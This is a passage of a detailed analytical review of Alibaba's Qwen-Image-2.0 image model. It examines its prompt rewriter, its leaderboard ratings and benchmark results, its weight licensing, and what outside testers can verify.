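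Expanding a request back into a full caption involves guesswork, because nothing in the request implies a brass lamp instead of daylight. Over many examples, the model learns what well-described pictures usually contain, but each example also trains it to reproduce incidental details of one particular image. Wu, Sun and Ma (2026), in *Prune to Expand*, studied this problem with the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one rewriter on captions that had raised an automatic preference score by 3.20 points when used as prompts, and another on captions that had raised it by only 0.13. The two rewriters scored almost the same on new requests, 27.27 and 27.13. The researchers concluded that much of the detail in a good caption is poor training material because it has little to do with the request.

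Having a language model delete whatever detail seemed irrelevant didn't work either. The first rewriter's score fell to 26.46, below the 26.73 that Qwen3.5-9B achieved with no training. The score rose to 27.59 when the researchers accepted a cut only if the resulting picture stayed about as good. The Qwen team's random operations don't separate useful detail from accidental detail, so its Prompt Enhancer probably learned some of both.

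### Why editing prompts are different

For editing, the team had a vision-language model condense long annotations into short instructions. They avoided random degradation because deleting the background from the text would not make the request vaguer when the accompanying picture still shows it, and deleting the wrong phrase could remove the requested edit.

The rewriter also has to add less description when the user is editing an image. If someone wants a hat on a cat, describing the cat again could change its fur. Hu and colleagues address this in Swift-Image by having the rewriter refer to the input pictures for anything they already show and write caption-style descriptions only of what is new or different. Zhao and colleagues also say that the rewriter should preserve the instruction faithfully, but they give no example of a rewritten edit.

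### Two stages of training

The first stage uses ordinary supervised learning to train the model to predict the next token of the trace and the annotation. This teaches the model the form of a good prompt, but also penalises any departure from the annotation, including a different lamp that would look just as good. *APE* (2026), a study of rewriting for generation and editing, points out that a request has no single correct rewrite.

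The second stage therefore scores the pictures made from the rewritten prompts. It uses GRPO again, this time to train the Prompt Enhancer, which writes several versions of a prompt. The image network then draws a picture from each version. Its parameters stay frozen, so the Prompt Enhancer can learn which phrasings work well with that network.

Zhao and colleagues combine three rewards. Vision-language models score visual consistency and aesthetic quality, and fixed rules check the text of the prompt. The team doesn't list the rules, but a length limit and a check that quoted wording survives would be natural choices. They also don't say whether the consistency score compares the picture with the user's request or with the rewritten prompt. Only a comparison with the user's request would penalise a rewrite that changes what the user asked for. *PromptEnhancer* describes a reward that scores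 each picture against the original request.

A picture's score also depends on its starting noise, so a mediocre prompt can score well by luck. In *Qwen-Image-PE*, Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect by giving every picture in a group the same seed. They also had a judge score the whole group side by side.

### Four pairs of pictures

The May report's evidence for the Prompt Enhancer is one figure showing images generated from four requests, before and after the module rewrote them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the module "consistently improves generation quality, prompt following, and reasoning performance". Four chosen examples can't establish consistency, and the report gives no scores or failure rates, but the examples do show several ways the module can help.

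The first prompt already describes the scene, a huge waterfall from melting glaciers with mist, rainbows and a castle above the clouds, so rewriting can mainly refine the composition and light. The second is for the Mona Lisa as a geisha in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints, with her smile and pose unchanged. The request doesn't include a picture, but a language model can still describe the painting's pose, with the right hand resting on the left wrist.

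The other two requests need exact content. One is the ink wash painting with *Yellow Crane Tower*, whose 56 characters the language model has to recall. The other asks for a four-by-four sudoku grid with the numbers 1 to 4 and three empty cells. There are about 4.3 billion ways to fill 16 cells with four numbers, and only 288 of them are valid sudokus. An image network can easily learn how a sudoku looks without learning to satisfy its rules. A language model can work out a grid first and put it in the prompt:

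| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | |

The image network then only has to draw 13 digits in the right places. A good result with either request therefore shows that the language model recalled or reasoned correctly and that the image network drew accurately. If the language model gets a character of the poem wrong, the image network will draw that wrong character clearly.

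### How much rewriting helps

Larger tests confirm that rewriting helps most when a request leaves something to be worked out. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, give the example of a cherry tree in winter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws it in blossom, because nothing in the prompt says otherwise, while a rewriter adds bare branches and snow. They used Qwen3-VL-32B as the rewriter and measured the percentage of each prompt's requirements that the picture met:

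| | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, prompts that need more detail | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, prompts that need inference | 37.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, prompts that need more detail | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, prompts that need inference | 42.0 | 61.6 |

Gains also vary by task. Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points across 24 categories, with a 15-point gain in counting objects, but text layout got slightly worse. A rewriter can also learn to work around a particular network's weaknesses. In *PEvolve* (2026), a language model revised a set of written rules for rewriting prompts based on the resulting pictures. For Qwen-Image-2.0, it produced a rule to split a large number of objects into small groups and state the subtotals.

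These results come from other rewriters. The closest relative of the Prompt Enhancer is the 9-billion-parameter rewriter in *Qwen-Image-PE*, which also starts from Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Qwen-Image-2.1 on Qwen-Image-Bench, against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had instructions for the task but no special training:

| | Original request | GPT-5.5 | Qwen-Image-PE-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
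| Quality | 55.09 | 55.62 | 57.28 |
| Aesthetics | 54.47 | 61.60 | 62.48 |
| Alignment | 54.59 | 62.11 | 60.72 |
| Real-world fidelity | 51.38 | 54.55 | 54.47 |
| Creative generation | 54.47 | 67.25 | 66.36 |
| Overall | 54.36 | 60.10 | 60.28 |

After training, a small model rewrites prompts about as well as a leading general one, which is useful for a company that has to run it for every picture. But any strong language model can achieve most of the improvement over the original requests. The trained rewriter improves the pictures' appearance more, while GPT-5.5's rewrites produce pictures that follow the request more closely.

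### Delay

Abdulrahman and colleagues measured the delay from rewriting with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 4.29 seconds per picture on one H100 processor. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter added 11%, or about half a second, and a 32-billion-parameter one added 64%, or 2.7 seconds. The Prompt Enhancer is about the size of the smaller rewriter, but it may take longer if it writes a reasoning trace before each prompt, as it learned to do in training. The delay matters most for the four-step model.

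The same researchers avoided most of it by training the image model's text encoder to turn a plain prompt into an encoding that works like the rewritten prompt's. On Qwen-Image-2.1, the trained encoder matched the rewriter on prompts that need more detail and kept 58% of the rewriter's gain on prompts that need inference. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method added only 1% to the generation time.

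### Unrequested detail

Rewriting adds things that the user never mentioned. *Prompt extension with Qwen Image 3.0*, a guide from Runware, which sells access to the successor model, compares pictures from the prompt "a desert road". The model drew a road, rocks and sky without rewriting, and added a sunset, cacti, a highway sign and a parked truck with lettering on it when the prompt was rewritten. Invented lettering can be a problem in an advertisement.

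Reinforcement learning may not remove such additions. A truck doesn't contradict "a desert road", so an image with one can still earn full reward for following the request, and it may earn more for aesthetics. *POET* (2025), a tool that varies prompts to give users more ideas, counters this by rewarding similarity to the original prompt as well as variety.

The risk is greater when the user has already written a careful prompt. Runware described an alpine cable car station and its exact position in the frame. The picture matched the description with rewriting off, but with rewriting on, the camera moved closer and the concrete and timber building became a chalet.

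*PEvolve* includes a larger test on Qwen-Image-2.0 itself, with 600 requests for each of three tasks. Another language model had already expanded every request, so the test shows what the built-in rewriter does to detailed prompts:

| | Built-in rewriting on | Built-in rewriting off |
|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| Objects with exact constraints | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Questions of knowledge | 65.1 | 67.2 |

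The second rewrite helped slightly with infographics and made other results worse. The differences are small, and chance could shift a knowledge score by about 2 points. But the same pattern appeared after the researchers had improved the first rewriter's rules. Alibaba Cloud leaves rewriting on by default and advises developers to turn it off when they need tighter control. Its interface returns a link to the picture without the rewritten prompt, so users can't see what the rewriter changed.

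### Variety

A detailed prompt fits fewer pictures than a vague one. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) measured this by generating six pictures from each of a set of long prompts, then from only the first sentence or first three sentences of each prompt. In every model tested, longer prompts produced more similar pictures.

Yet Alibaba Cloud recommends rewriting to users who want more diverse content. Both can be right, because variety can come from the rewriter as well as from the starting noise. Six pictures made from one rewritten prompt may all show the same cat by the same window, but rewriting the prompt separately for each picture can put the cat in six different rooms. Runware found that two calls with the same prompt and seed gave different pictures because the model rewrote the prompt each time. Runware could reproduce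 a picture only with rewriting off.

The net effect is probably modest. *DiverseVAR* (2025), which studied a different type of image model, found that rewriting increased variety a little, but often changed only the wording when a prompt was already specific. The rewriting method seems to matter little. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the average distance between pictures ranged from 0.18 to 0.21 across five methods on one set of prompts, and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another. None of these studies tested the Prompt Enhancer.

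### What the rankings measure

A ranking can apply to the image network alone or to the whole system, including the rewriter. The whole system matters to someone using Alibaba's service, but a score for it gives little information about the autoencoder, the transformer or their training. Zhao and colleagues don't mention whether the Prompt Enhancer was on when the public arena LMArena collected the votes behind the model's Elo rating. It was probably on, since the service rewrites prompts by default.

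Qwen-Image-Bench's table of competing models includes a product called Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, whose six scores are identical to those of the RL model in the June reinforcement learning report. The RL scores therefore probably come from the commercial model, which would have used the rewriter unless the testers turned it off. The base model may have used it too, because its score for creative generation was well above the 54.47 that Qwen-Image-2.1 achieved with original requests. If both models used it, rewriting wouldn't explain the gain from reinforcement learning.

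Rewriting the prompt can change which model ranks higher. Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 54.36 overall without rewriting, below Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's 57.84, but 60.28 with the 9-billion-parameter rewriter.

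## How Qwen-Image-2.0 compares with other image models

Zhao and colleagues compare their model's pictures with those from other companies' models, using a public rating and a set of examples. The rating comes from LMArena, a site where visitors choose between pictures from two unnamed models. On 22 April 2026, Qwen-Image-2.0 had a rating of 1168 for generating pictures from text, which put it ninth overall and first among Chinese models. It ranked ahead of the original Nano Banana, which Google released in August 2025.

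### How votes become a rating

LMArena has since changed its name to Arena. According to DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the rankings with commentary, Arena calculates its ratings from visitors' votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength and predicts the odds of a win from the ratio of two competitors' strengths.

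Suppose model A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. On the Elo scale, each of the 60% pairings is a lead of about 70.4 points, so A leads C by about 141.

DataLearner's copy dates from 25 May 2026 and covers 64 models, including these:

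| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 1388 ± 6 | 40,350 |
| 2 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1271 ± 5 | 70,937 |
| 13 | Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, version of 22 April | 1168 ± 8 | 5,170 |
| 19 | Original Nano Banana (Google) | 1152 ± 3 | 779,780 |
| 20 | HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct (Tencent) | 1151 ± 3 | 172,943 |
| 26 | Qwen-Image-2512 | 1130 ± 4 | 70,034 |
| 33 | Qwen-Image-2.0, version of 3 March | 1115 ± 4 | 53,634 |

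Qwen-Image-2.0's rating of 1168 hadn't changed since April, but the model had dropped from ninth to 13th place as more rivals moved above it. Its 16-point lead over the original Nano Banana means voters should prefer its picture about 52% of the time. The lead is real, since the margins of error don't overlap, but hardly noticeable. Against GPT Image 2, the model should win only 22% of the time. Its margin of error of ±8 points overlaps with those of every model from 10th to 16th place, so its exact rank means little.

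### Which version the voters saw

Zhao and colleagues don't specify which version of Qwen-Image-2.0 was rated 1168, and the figure matches neither rating in the June reinforcement learning report. It is the rating of "Qwen Image 2.0 Pro 2026-04-22". Arena (2026) announced on 23 April that this version had entered its leaderboard in ninth place, and DataLearner's table lists it at 1168.

Alibaba sells a standard and a Pro version of Qwen-Image-2.0. On Arena, the standard version scored 53 points below Pro and 37 points below the original Nano Banana, so the claim that Qwen-Image-2.0 outperforms Nano Banana is true only of Pro.

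The standard version's rating of 1115 matches the one Xu and colleagues report for their model before reinforcement learning. If this isn't a coincidence, their "before" and "after" ratings compare two commercial products, the standard version and Pro. Alibaba Cloud describes Pro on its catalogue page, *qwen-image-2.0-pro*, as having the strongest text rendering in the 2.0 series. The two products may differ in more than reinforcement learning, so some of the 78-point gain could have other causes.

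The "after" rating of 1193 is probably for a later Pro version. Alibaba Cloud lists one dated 22 June, and Arena gave Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro 1191 points in August. Alibaba hasn't confirmed that the rating is for that version.

In its April announcement, Arena also ranked the model 17th for single-image editing. Zhao and colleagues mention its ninth place for generation but not this result, although they present the model as equally suited to both tasks.

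### The launch rankings and two borrowed scores

Some articles rank the model much higher. Aigazine's *Alibaba Drops Qwen-Image-2.0* puts it third for generation, with a rating of 1029, and second for editing, with 1034. These results date from the February launch and come from AI Arena, a separate voting platform that Alibaba runs. *Qwen-Image-2.0*, an apparently unofficial website about the model, lists the two leaders in generation as Google's Nano Banana Pro, with 1050, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with 1043.

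The ratings of 1029 on AI Arena and 1168 on LMArena can't be compared, because each platform sets its own scale and ratings are only meaningful relative to others on the same platform. The rankings aren't comparable either, because the February ranking covered an earlier version of the model and predated GPT Image 2 and the April Pro version. LMArena is the better source for comparisons with other companies because none of the competitors runs it. The model placed 17th for editing there, compared with second on AI Arena.

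Lablab's page *Qwen-Image-2.0* lists the model as first in both AI Arena rankings, which contradicts the launch results. It also gives the model a score of 88.32 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures match long, detailed prompts, but that is the first Qwen-Image's score from the August 2025 *Qwen-Image Technical Report*. Lablab's comparison score for FLUX.1, 83.84, also appears in that report.

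Other websites give Qwen-Image-2.0 a score of 0.91 on GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions. This score also comes from the 2025 report, but it is for a version of the first model with extra reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' evaluation includes neither test, so neither number is valid in a comparison involving Qwen-Image-2.0.

### What a single rating hides

A Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor is equally strong on every kind of prompt, but an image model can be excellent at Chinese posters and mediocre at cartoons. Its overall rating then depends on how often visitors ask for each. Arena also publishes ratings by category, and its April announcement listed three top-ten places for Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro: sixth for portraits, seventh for photorealistic and cinematic pictures, and seventh for art. Text rendering, the skill Alibaba promotes most, is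 also a category but wasn't listed, so the model probably ranked lower in it.

Arena prompts may rarely ask for long Chinese texts, so that doesn't prove the model is bad at them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate arena for pictures and shows a selection of its prompts on its page *Qwen Image 2.0 Pro (2026-04-22)*. The prompts shown are all in English and ask for short lettering, such as "HELLO" on a poster or the company's name in carnival lights. They don't test whether a model can write out a 300-character essay.

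Arena votes are also better evidence of visual appeal than of accuracy, because voters often miss errors in text. Anyone can see at once which of two pictures has nicer light, but checking a page of small Chinese characters takes minutes and requires knowing Chinese.

The margins of error cover only chance variation in the votes, and ratings can shift by far more than that. In late April, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that GPT Image 2 led the ranking by more than 240 points, the largest gap in the ranking's history. By 25 May, the lead was 117 points. GPT Image 2 was still clearly first, but a rating from a model's first days on the site, like the 1168 in Zhao and colleagues' report, deserves some caution. That rating held up for at least a month.

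Agreement between separate arenas is more convincing than either one alone. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* includes models released up to September 2026:

| Place (of 165) | Model | Rating | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GPT Image 2 (high) | 1171 | $211 |
| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | 1124 | $67 |
| 11 | Nano Banana Pro | 1100 | $134 |
| 20 | Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, version of 22 April | 1029 | $75 |
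| 21 | Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 1028 | $30 |
| 54 | Original Nano Banana | 986 | $39 |
| 71 | Qwen-Image-2.0, version of 3 March | 961 | $35 |
| 105 | First Qwen-Image | 888 | $20 |

Pro's rating of 1029 is unrelated to the identical rating on AI Arena in February. The order is the same as on LMArena, with Pro above the original Nano Banana and the standard version below it. Both versions rate far above the first Qwen-Image, which supports Alibaba's claim of substantial progress over its earlier models.

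The claim to first place among Chinese models is weaker here. Pro still has the highest rating of the Chinese models released by April 2026, but it leads Seedream 4.0 by only one point, and each rating has a margin of error of ±9 points. Seedream 4.0 came out seven months earlier and costs less than half as much. Nano Banana 2 is also slightly cheaper than Pro and rates 95 points higher.

### Alibaba's own benchmark

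A benchmark with fixed prompts avoids some of these problems, because every model gets the same tasks and a judge can check details that a voter would miss. Li and colleagues built Qwen-Image-Bench for this purpose with professional artists. Its five main categories divide into 23 abilities and then into 56 narrow criteria, such as whether animals look right and whether hands touch what they hold.

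The team first picked at least three criteria for each prompt, preferably from three different pillars. Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2, then drafted the prompt in English and Chinese and noted how it would test each criterion. As an invented example, a draft testing animals, physical contact and lettering might ask for a vet bandaging a fox's paw under a sign with the clinic's opening hours. Artists removed trivial or ambiguous drafts and rewrote weak ones. The final set has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long.

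The judge is a version of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B that scores each picture on all 56 criteria. Xu and colleagues report that it was trained on more than 130,000 pictures with their prompts, which the 80 annotators labelled without knowing which model had made each picture. At least three annotators reviewed each one, so each annotator made nearly 5,000 judgements on average.

The judge's rankings have a correlation of 0.92 with those of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure covers the 18 models in the benchmark, the judge typically ranks a model about two places away from where the experts would.

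Xu and colleagues give the results for a slightly different selection of models, including these:

| | Overall | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment | Real-world fidelity | Creative generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 58.65 | 67.53 | 65.85 | 57.38 | 75.23 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 59.82 | 54.77 | 61.08 | 62.40 | 54.28 | 67.05 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 55.14 | 60.88 | 61.72 | 53.95 | 66.35 |
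| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 55.67 | 60.26 | 61.25 | 54.07 | 66.23 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | 57.84 | 54.39 | 58.67 | 59.28 | 51.83 | 64.94 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 57.22 | 52.55 | 58.40 | 58.90 | 51.92 | 65.29 |
| FLUX 2 Max | 55.33 | 53.64 | 56.85 | 57.35 | 49.35 | 56.50 |
| First Qwen-Image | 49.23 | 48.44 | 52.25 | 50.72 | 43.16 | 47.30 |

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL comes fifth. It leads Seedream 5.0 by 0.62 points, mostly because of its higher quality score, while Seedream scores slightly higher on real-world fidelity and creative generation. Without margins of error, that lead isn't enough to call one model better. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL scores 8.61 points higher than the first Qwen-Image and 6.85 points lower than GPT Image 2.

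Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro's fifth place on this benchmark is consistent with its 13th place on LMArena in May, because the benchmark leaves out several companies. Without the models from Microsoft, xAI, Luma AI and Recraft, it would be fifth on LMArena too, behind Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and two OpenAI models.

GPT Image 2 scores highest on all five pillars, and its largest lead over Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, about 10 points, is in creative generation. This is strong evidence because any bias in Alibaba's criteria or its judge should favour Alibaba's own pictures. The lead also holds for Chinese prompts. Li and colleagues give GPT Image 2 an overall score of 65.2 in English and 64.7 in Chinese, and Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro is fifth in both.

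Even the best models scored no higher than 44 out of 100 for anatomy, animals, physical logic or contact between objects.

### A Chinese essay and a cat in a hat

The example pictures in Zhao and colleagues' report suggest a very different ranking. One prompt asks for a scroll painting of a scholar beside a stream, with the whole "Orchid Pavilion" preface in small brush characters, running from top to bottom and from right to left. The prompt includes the full text, so the models only have to draw it. Zhao and colleagues describe the results like this:

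| Model | Result, according to Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Characters far too small, with frequent errors |
| Nano Banana Pro | Some passages repeated, several wrong characters |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Uneven character sizes, many errors |
| Wan2.7 Pro (Alibaba) | Mostly unrelated text |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Small, barely legible characters, frequent errors |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Almost no errors, lettering that suits the painting |

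Zhao and colleagues conclude that "only Qwen-Image-2.0 successfully fulfills the text-rendering objective". That may well be right for this one set of pictures. Drawing several hundred characters is hard because small error rates add up. A model that draws 99% of characters correctly would make about three mistakes in a text of this length and produce a flawless copy only about once in 25 attempts. But the researchers, who developed Qwen-Image-2.0, describe errors only as "negligible" or "frequent" and don't count the wrong characters for any model.

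In one editing example, the models were given a picture of a cat and another with a hat. They had to put a carrot and a tissue in front of the cat, with the carrot on the left, and put the hat on its head without changing its expression or posture. According to Zhao and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed the cat's fur, Wan2.7 Pro changed its posture, and Seedream 5.0 Lite put the objects behind it. Readers can clearly see these failures in the pictures. The only complaint about Nano Banana Pro is that the added objects look unrealistic, which is more a matter of taste. GPT Image 2 is included in the generation comparisons but not the editing ones.

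The examples show that Qwen-Image-2.0 can do these things, which is informative for a text as long as the "Orchid Pavilion" preface, but not that it does them reliably or that its rivals can't. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the prompts or how many pictures each model made. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, ten attempts with different starting noise will produce at least one good picture 89% of the time.

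Choosing prompts can have the same effect even if every model gets one attempt. If Qwen-Image-2.0 and five rivals each succeeded on half of all prompts, independently of one another, Qwen-Image-2.0 would be the only one to succeed on an average of 1 prompt in 64, or about three in a test of 200. Each rival would also be the only one to succeed on about three. A report that showed only Qwen-Image-2.0's three would make it look better than the others, even though all six were equally good.

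Nothing suggests that the Qwen team searched for such cases, but a team that has spent months on long Chinese text will naturally test it and print the pictures that came out well. GPT Image 2 could be worse at copying a classical essay and still be better at most other things, as both the arenas and Alibaba's own benchmark indicate. The team could test the narrower claim about Chinese text by choosing a hundred passages in advance, having each model draw each one once, and publishing the number of wrong characters.

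### Standing in late 2026

Qwen-Image-2.0 has kept its rating on Arena but fallen in rank. A table of 86 models that Arena published in late 2026 lists an Alibaba model in 25th place, with a rating of 1190 ± 6. This is almost certainly Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, which was rated 1191 in August. Allowing for the margins of error, its true place is between 23rd and 28th. The leading model, from OpenAI, is rated 1428, so voters should prefer its picture to the Alibaba model's about four times in five.

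Alibaba's newer models have also overtaken Qwen-Image-2.0. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro entered Arena in August in fifth place with 1263 points, 72 more than 2.0 Pro. Its lead was larger for cartoons (86 points) and commercial design (78 points). By 29 November, Arena listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in the art category, where no version of 2.0 made the top 15.

The two arenas' ratings differ on how much better version 2.1 is than 2.0 Pro. Artificial Analysis rates 2.1 at 1035, only 6 points higher and well within the margin of error. Arena lists an Alibaba model with a research licence, probably 2.1, at 1227, which would be a 37-point lead. The ratings agree more closely on Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. Artificial Analysis puts it 59 points above 2.0 Pro, and it costs $40 per 1,000 pictures instead of $75, so customers have little reason to choose the older model.

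## What Alibaba released and what outsiders can check

Alibaba offers Qwen-Image-2.0 as a paid service but doesn't appear to have published its weights, the learned parameters people need to run the model on their own computers. Outsiders can test 2.0 through that service, and since September 2026 they have also been able to download and inspect a close relative, Qwen-Image-2.1.

### Weights and licences

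| Model | Launch | Public weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | Apparently not | None for weights |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | Apparently not | None for weights |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Yes | Qwen Research License |
| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | Yes | Qwen Research License |

Qwen released the first model's weights and technical report together. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and VentureBeat presented it to businesses as a free alternative to proprietary image generators. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, lists three later models with the same licence: Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512.

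Alibaba broke with this practice for version 2.0, offering the model through its chatbot, Qwen Chat, and a programming interface (API) for developers. On the Hugging Face page for the report by Zhao and colleagues, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open source. Another put the chances at 50/50, because Alibaba had recently published a report but no weights for Qwen 3.5 Omni, and weights but no report for Qwen 3.5.

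In August 2026, three months after the report came out, the report's Hugging Face page still had no link to a model. This alone is weak evidence that Alibaba hadn't published the weights, because Hugging Face adds the link only if a model's description cites the paper. But Cornelißen's late-September list of open predecessors doesn't include 2.0 either. If Alibaba had published the weights, the articles comparing 2.1's licence with those of earlier models would almost certainly have mentioned it.

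The evidence on whether 3.0's weights are public is less direct. Alibaba sells access to the model, and in November Arena named 2.1 the best open model for art, although 3.0-Pro has a higher overall rating. If 3.0-Pro's weights were public, Arena would probably have chosen it instead.

Alibaba published the weights of 2.1 on 20 September 2026 on Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. The licence permits use "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY", according to Cornelißen, and companies must email Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory for a separate commercial licence. The same terms apply to Turbo and to Unsloth's compressed edition.

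TechNode nevertheless called 2.1 "open-source". By the usual definition, an open-source licence can't exclude commercial use, so "open weights" is more accurate. The French site Developpez.com mentions the licence change in the headline of its article *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. Cornelißen considers the change the main news about the release, because a company that built a product on the first Qwen-Image can't simply upgrade. The older models keep their Apache licence, so he expects many companies to stay with them although they are weaker.

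The restriction matters much less for checking the technical report. Research and evaluation are allowed, and Martindale reports that 2.1 runs on a consumer graphics card, so a university group or a hobbyist can examine it.

### What version 2.1 reveals about 2.0

The two models have a lot in common:

| | Qwen-Image-2.0, according to its report | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL |
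| Generation and editing | One model | One model |
| Native resolution | 2K | 2K |
| Image transformer | "Unified stream", size not given | 32 single-stream layers, 7 billion parameters |
| Prompt rewriter | Trained from Qwen3.5-9B | Trained from Qwen3.5-9B |
| Reference pictures | Several, no maximum given | Up to 10 |
| Transparent pictures | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Marking the area to edit | Not mentioned | With a circle, a brush stroke or a mask |

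The 32-layer figure from Cornelißen supports reading "unified stream" as one set of weights for text and images. It also shows that 2.1 isn't just the first model's transformer with one stream removed, which would have 60 layers with a width of 3,072. Seven billion parameters over 32 layers is about 219 million per layer. A layer with the usual proportions has about 12 × width² parameters, so the width would be around 4,300, or slightly less if the modulation takes up a noticeable share. The Qwen team therefore made 2.1 shallower and wider than the first model, and may have done the same with 2.0.

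The downloadable files can settle several other questions for 2.1, because the shape of each matrix shows how the network works:

- **Patch size.** If the autoencoder has 64 channels, the transformer's input layer takes 64 numbers per token for patch size 1 and 256 for patch size 2. This determines whether the stronger compression reduced the number of tokens.
- **Modulation.** The standard form produces six lists of numbers per block, two of which are offsets. Without offsets there would be four.
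- **SwiGLU.** A feed-forward layer with SwiGLU has two expansion matrices instead of one, though some software stores them as a single matrix of double width.

Outsiders can also run the model and record its largest activations at each noise level. Modest activations would support the Qwen team's account of SwiGLU but not prove it.

The autoencoder is the component most likely to have changed. A transparent picture has four values per pixel, three for colour and one for opacity. The autoencoder in 2.1 probably has to compress and restore all four, whereas Zhao and colleagues don't describe this ability in 2.0. Reconstruction scores for the 2.1 autoencoder would therefore be evidence about Alibaba's general method but wouldn't confirm the 33.42 dB reported for 2.0.

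Version 2.1 came out four months after the report, and according to Cornelißen its model card advertises reworked typography, portrait lighting and detail. It may have had training that 2.0 never had, so whether 2.1 can write a long Chinese text without errors doesn't show whether 2.0 can. The 2.1 weights are useful for finding out how a model of this kind works, but judging the quality of 2.0's pictures requires testing 2.0 itself.

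### Testing 2.0 through the service

Anyone can send the prompts printed in the report to Alibaba's service and count the errors. At the price Artificial Analysis lists for the Pro version, a test with 1,000 different Chinese passages would cost $75. If the success rate were 50%, the test would measure it to within about 3 percentage points. A test with 100 passages would cost $7.50 and measure it to within about 10 points. Most of the effort would go into checking the characters.

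Such a test could also cover claims that Zhao and colleagues support only with examples. They say the model handles "a wide range of languages" and show sample pictures, but they give no error rates and no list of supported languages. Readers of Arabic, Thai or Hindi could find out in an afternoon how well the model writes their script.

The report's abstract cites "extensive human evaluations" that show substantial improvements over earlier Qwen models. The evaluation section contains LMArena results and hand-picked comparisons, but no human study by the team that gives the number of raters, their instructions or margins of error. The phrase may just refer to LMArena's votes. If so, the evidence is public and independent, but it is the same evidence the report presents elsewhere.

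The service doesn't expose the latents, the number of denoising steps or the rewritten prompt, so testers can measure the whole system's output but can't tell which part is responsible for it. They can time a request, but that time also includes prompt rewriting, waiting and data transfer. Alibaba can also change or withdraw a version, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

### What a team would need to rebuild the model

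The May report is more specific about the main training run than about anything else. Besides the step counts, batch sizes and learning rates, it gives the weight decay (0.001), which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and the gradient clipping threshold (1.0), which stops an unusual batch from causing a huge update. Much of the rest is missing:

| Part | Published in the May report | Missing |
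|---|---|---|
| Data | Kinds of pictures and captions, order of the filters | Number of pictures, sources, filter thresholds |
| Autoencoder | f16c64 format, kinds of losses | Weights of the losses, schedule for relaxing the alignment |
| Transformer | Types of layers | Depth, width, patch size |
| Main training | Steps, batch sizes, learning rates | Steps at each resolution, hardware, total computing |
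| Reinforcement learning | Five rewards, use of guidance | Human ratings, reward weights, exact objective |
| Distillation | Training formula | Prompts, number of updates, guidance strength |
| Speed | 40 steps and 4 passes | Seconds per picture |

The companion reports fill some of these gaps, especially for the autoencoder, but they partly describe different versions of the components. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report contains no ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its effect. Without them, a team on a small budget can't tell which components are worth copying.

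Based on the training figures, pre-training and continual pre-training together took roughly 1 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, if the batch sizes follow the same order as the resolutions. Under that assumption, the two stages covered between 2.5 and 7.1 quadrillion target pixels. That is 2.5 to 7 trillion image tokens if each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 10 to 28 trillion if it covers 16 by 16. The estimate uses 7 billion parameters and a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

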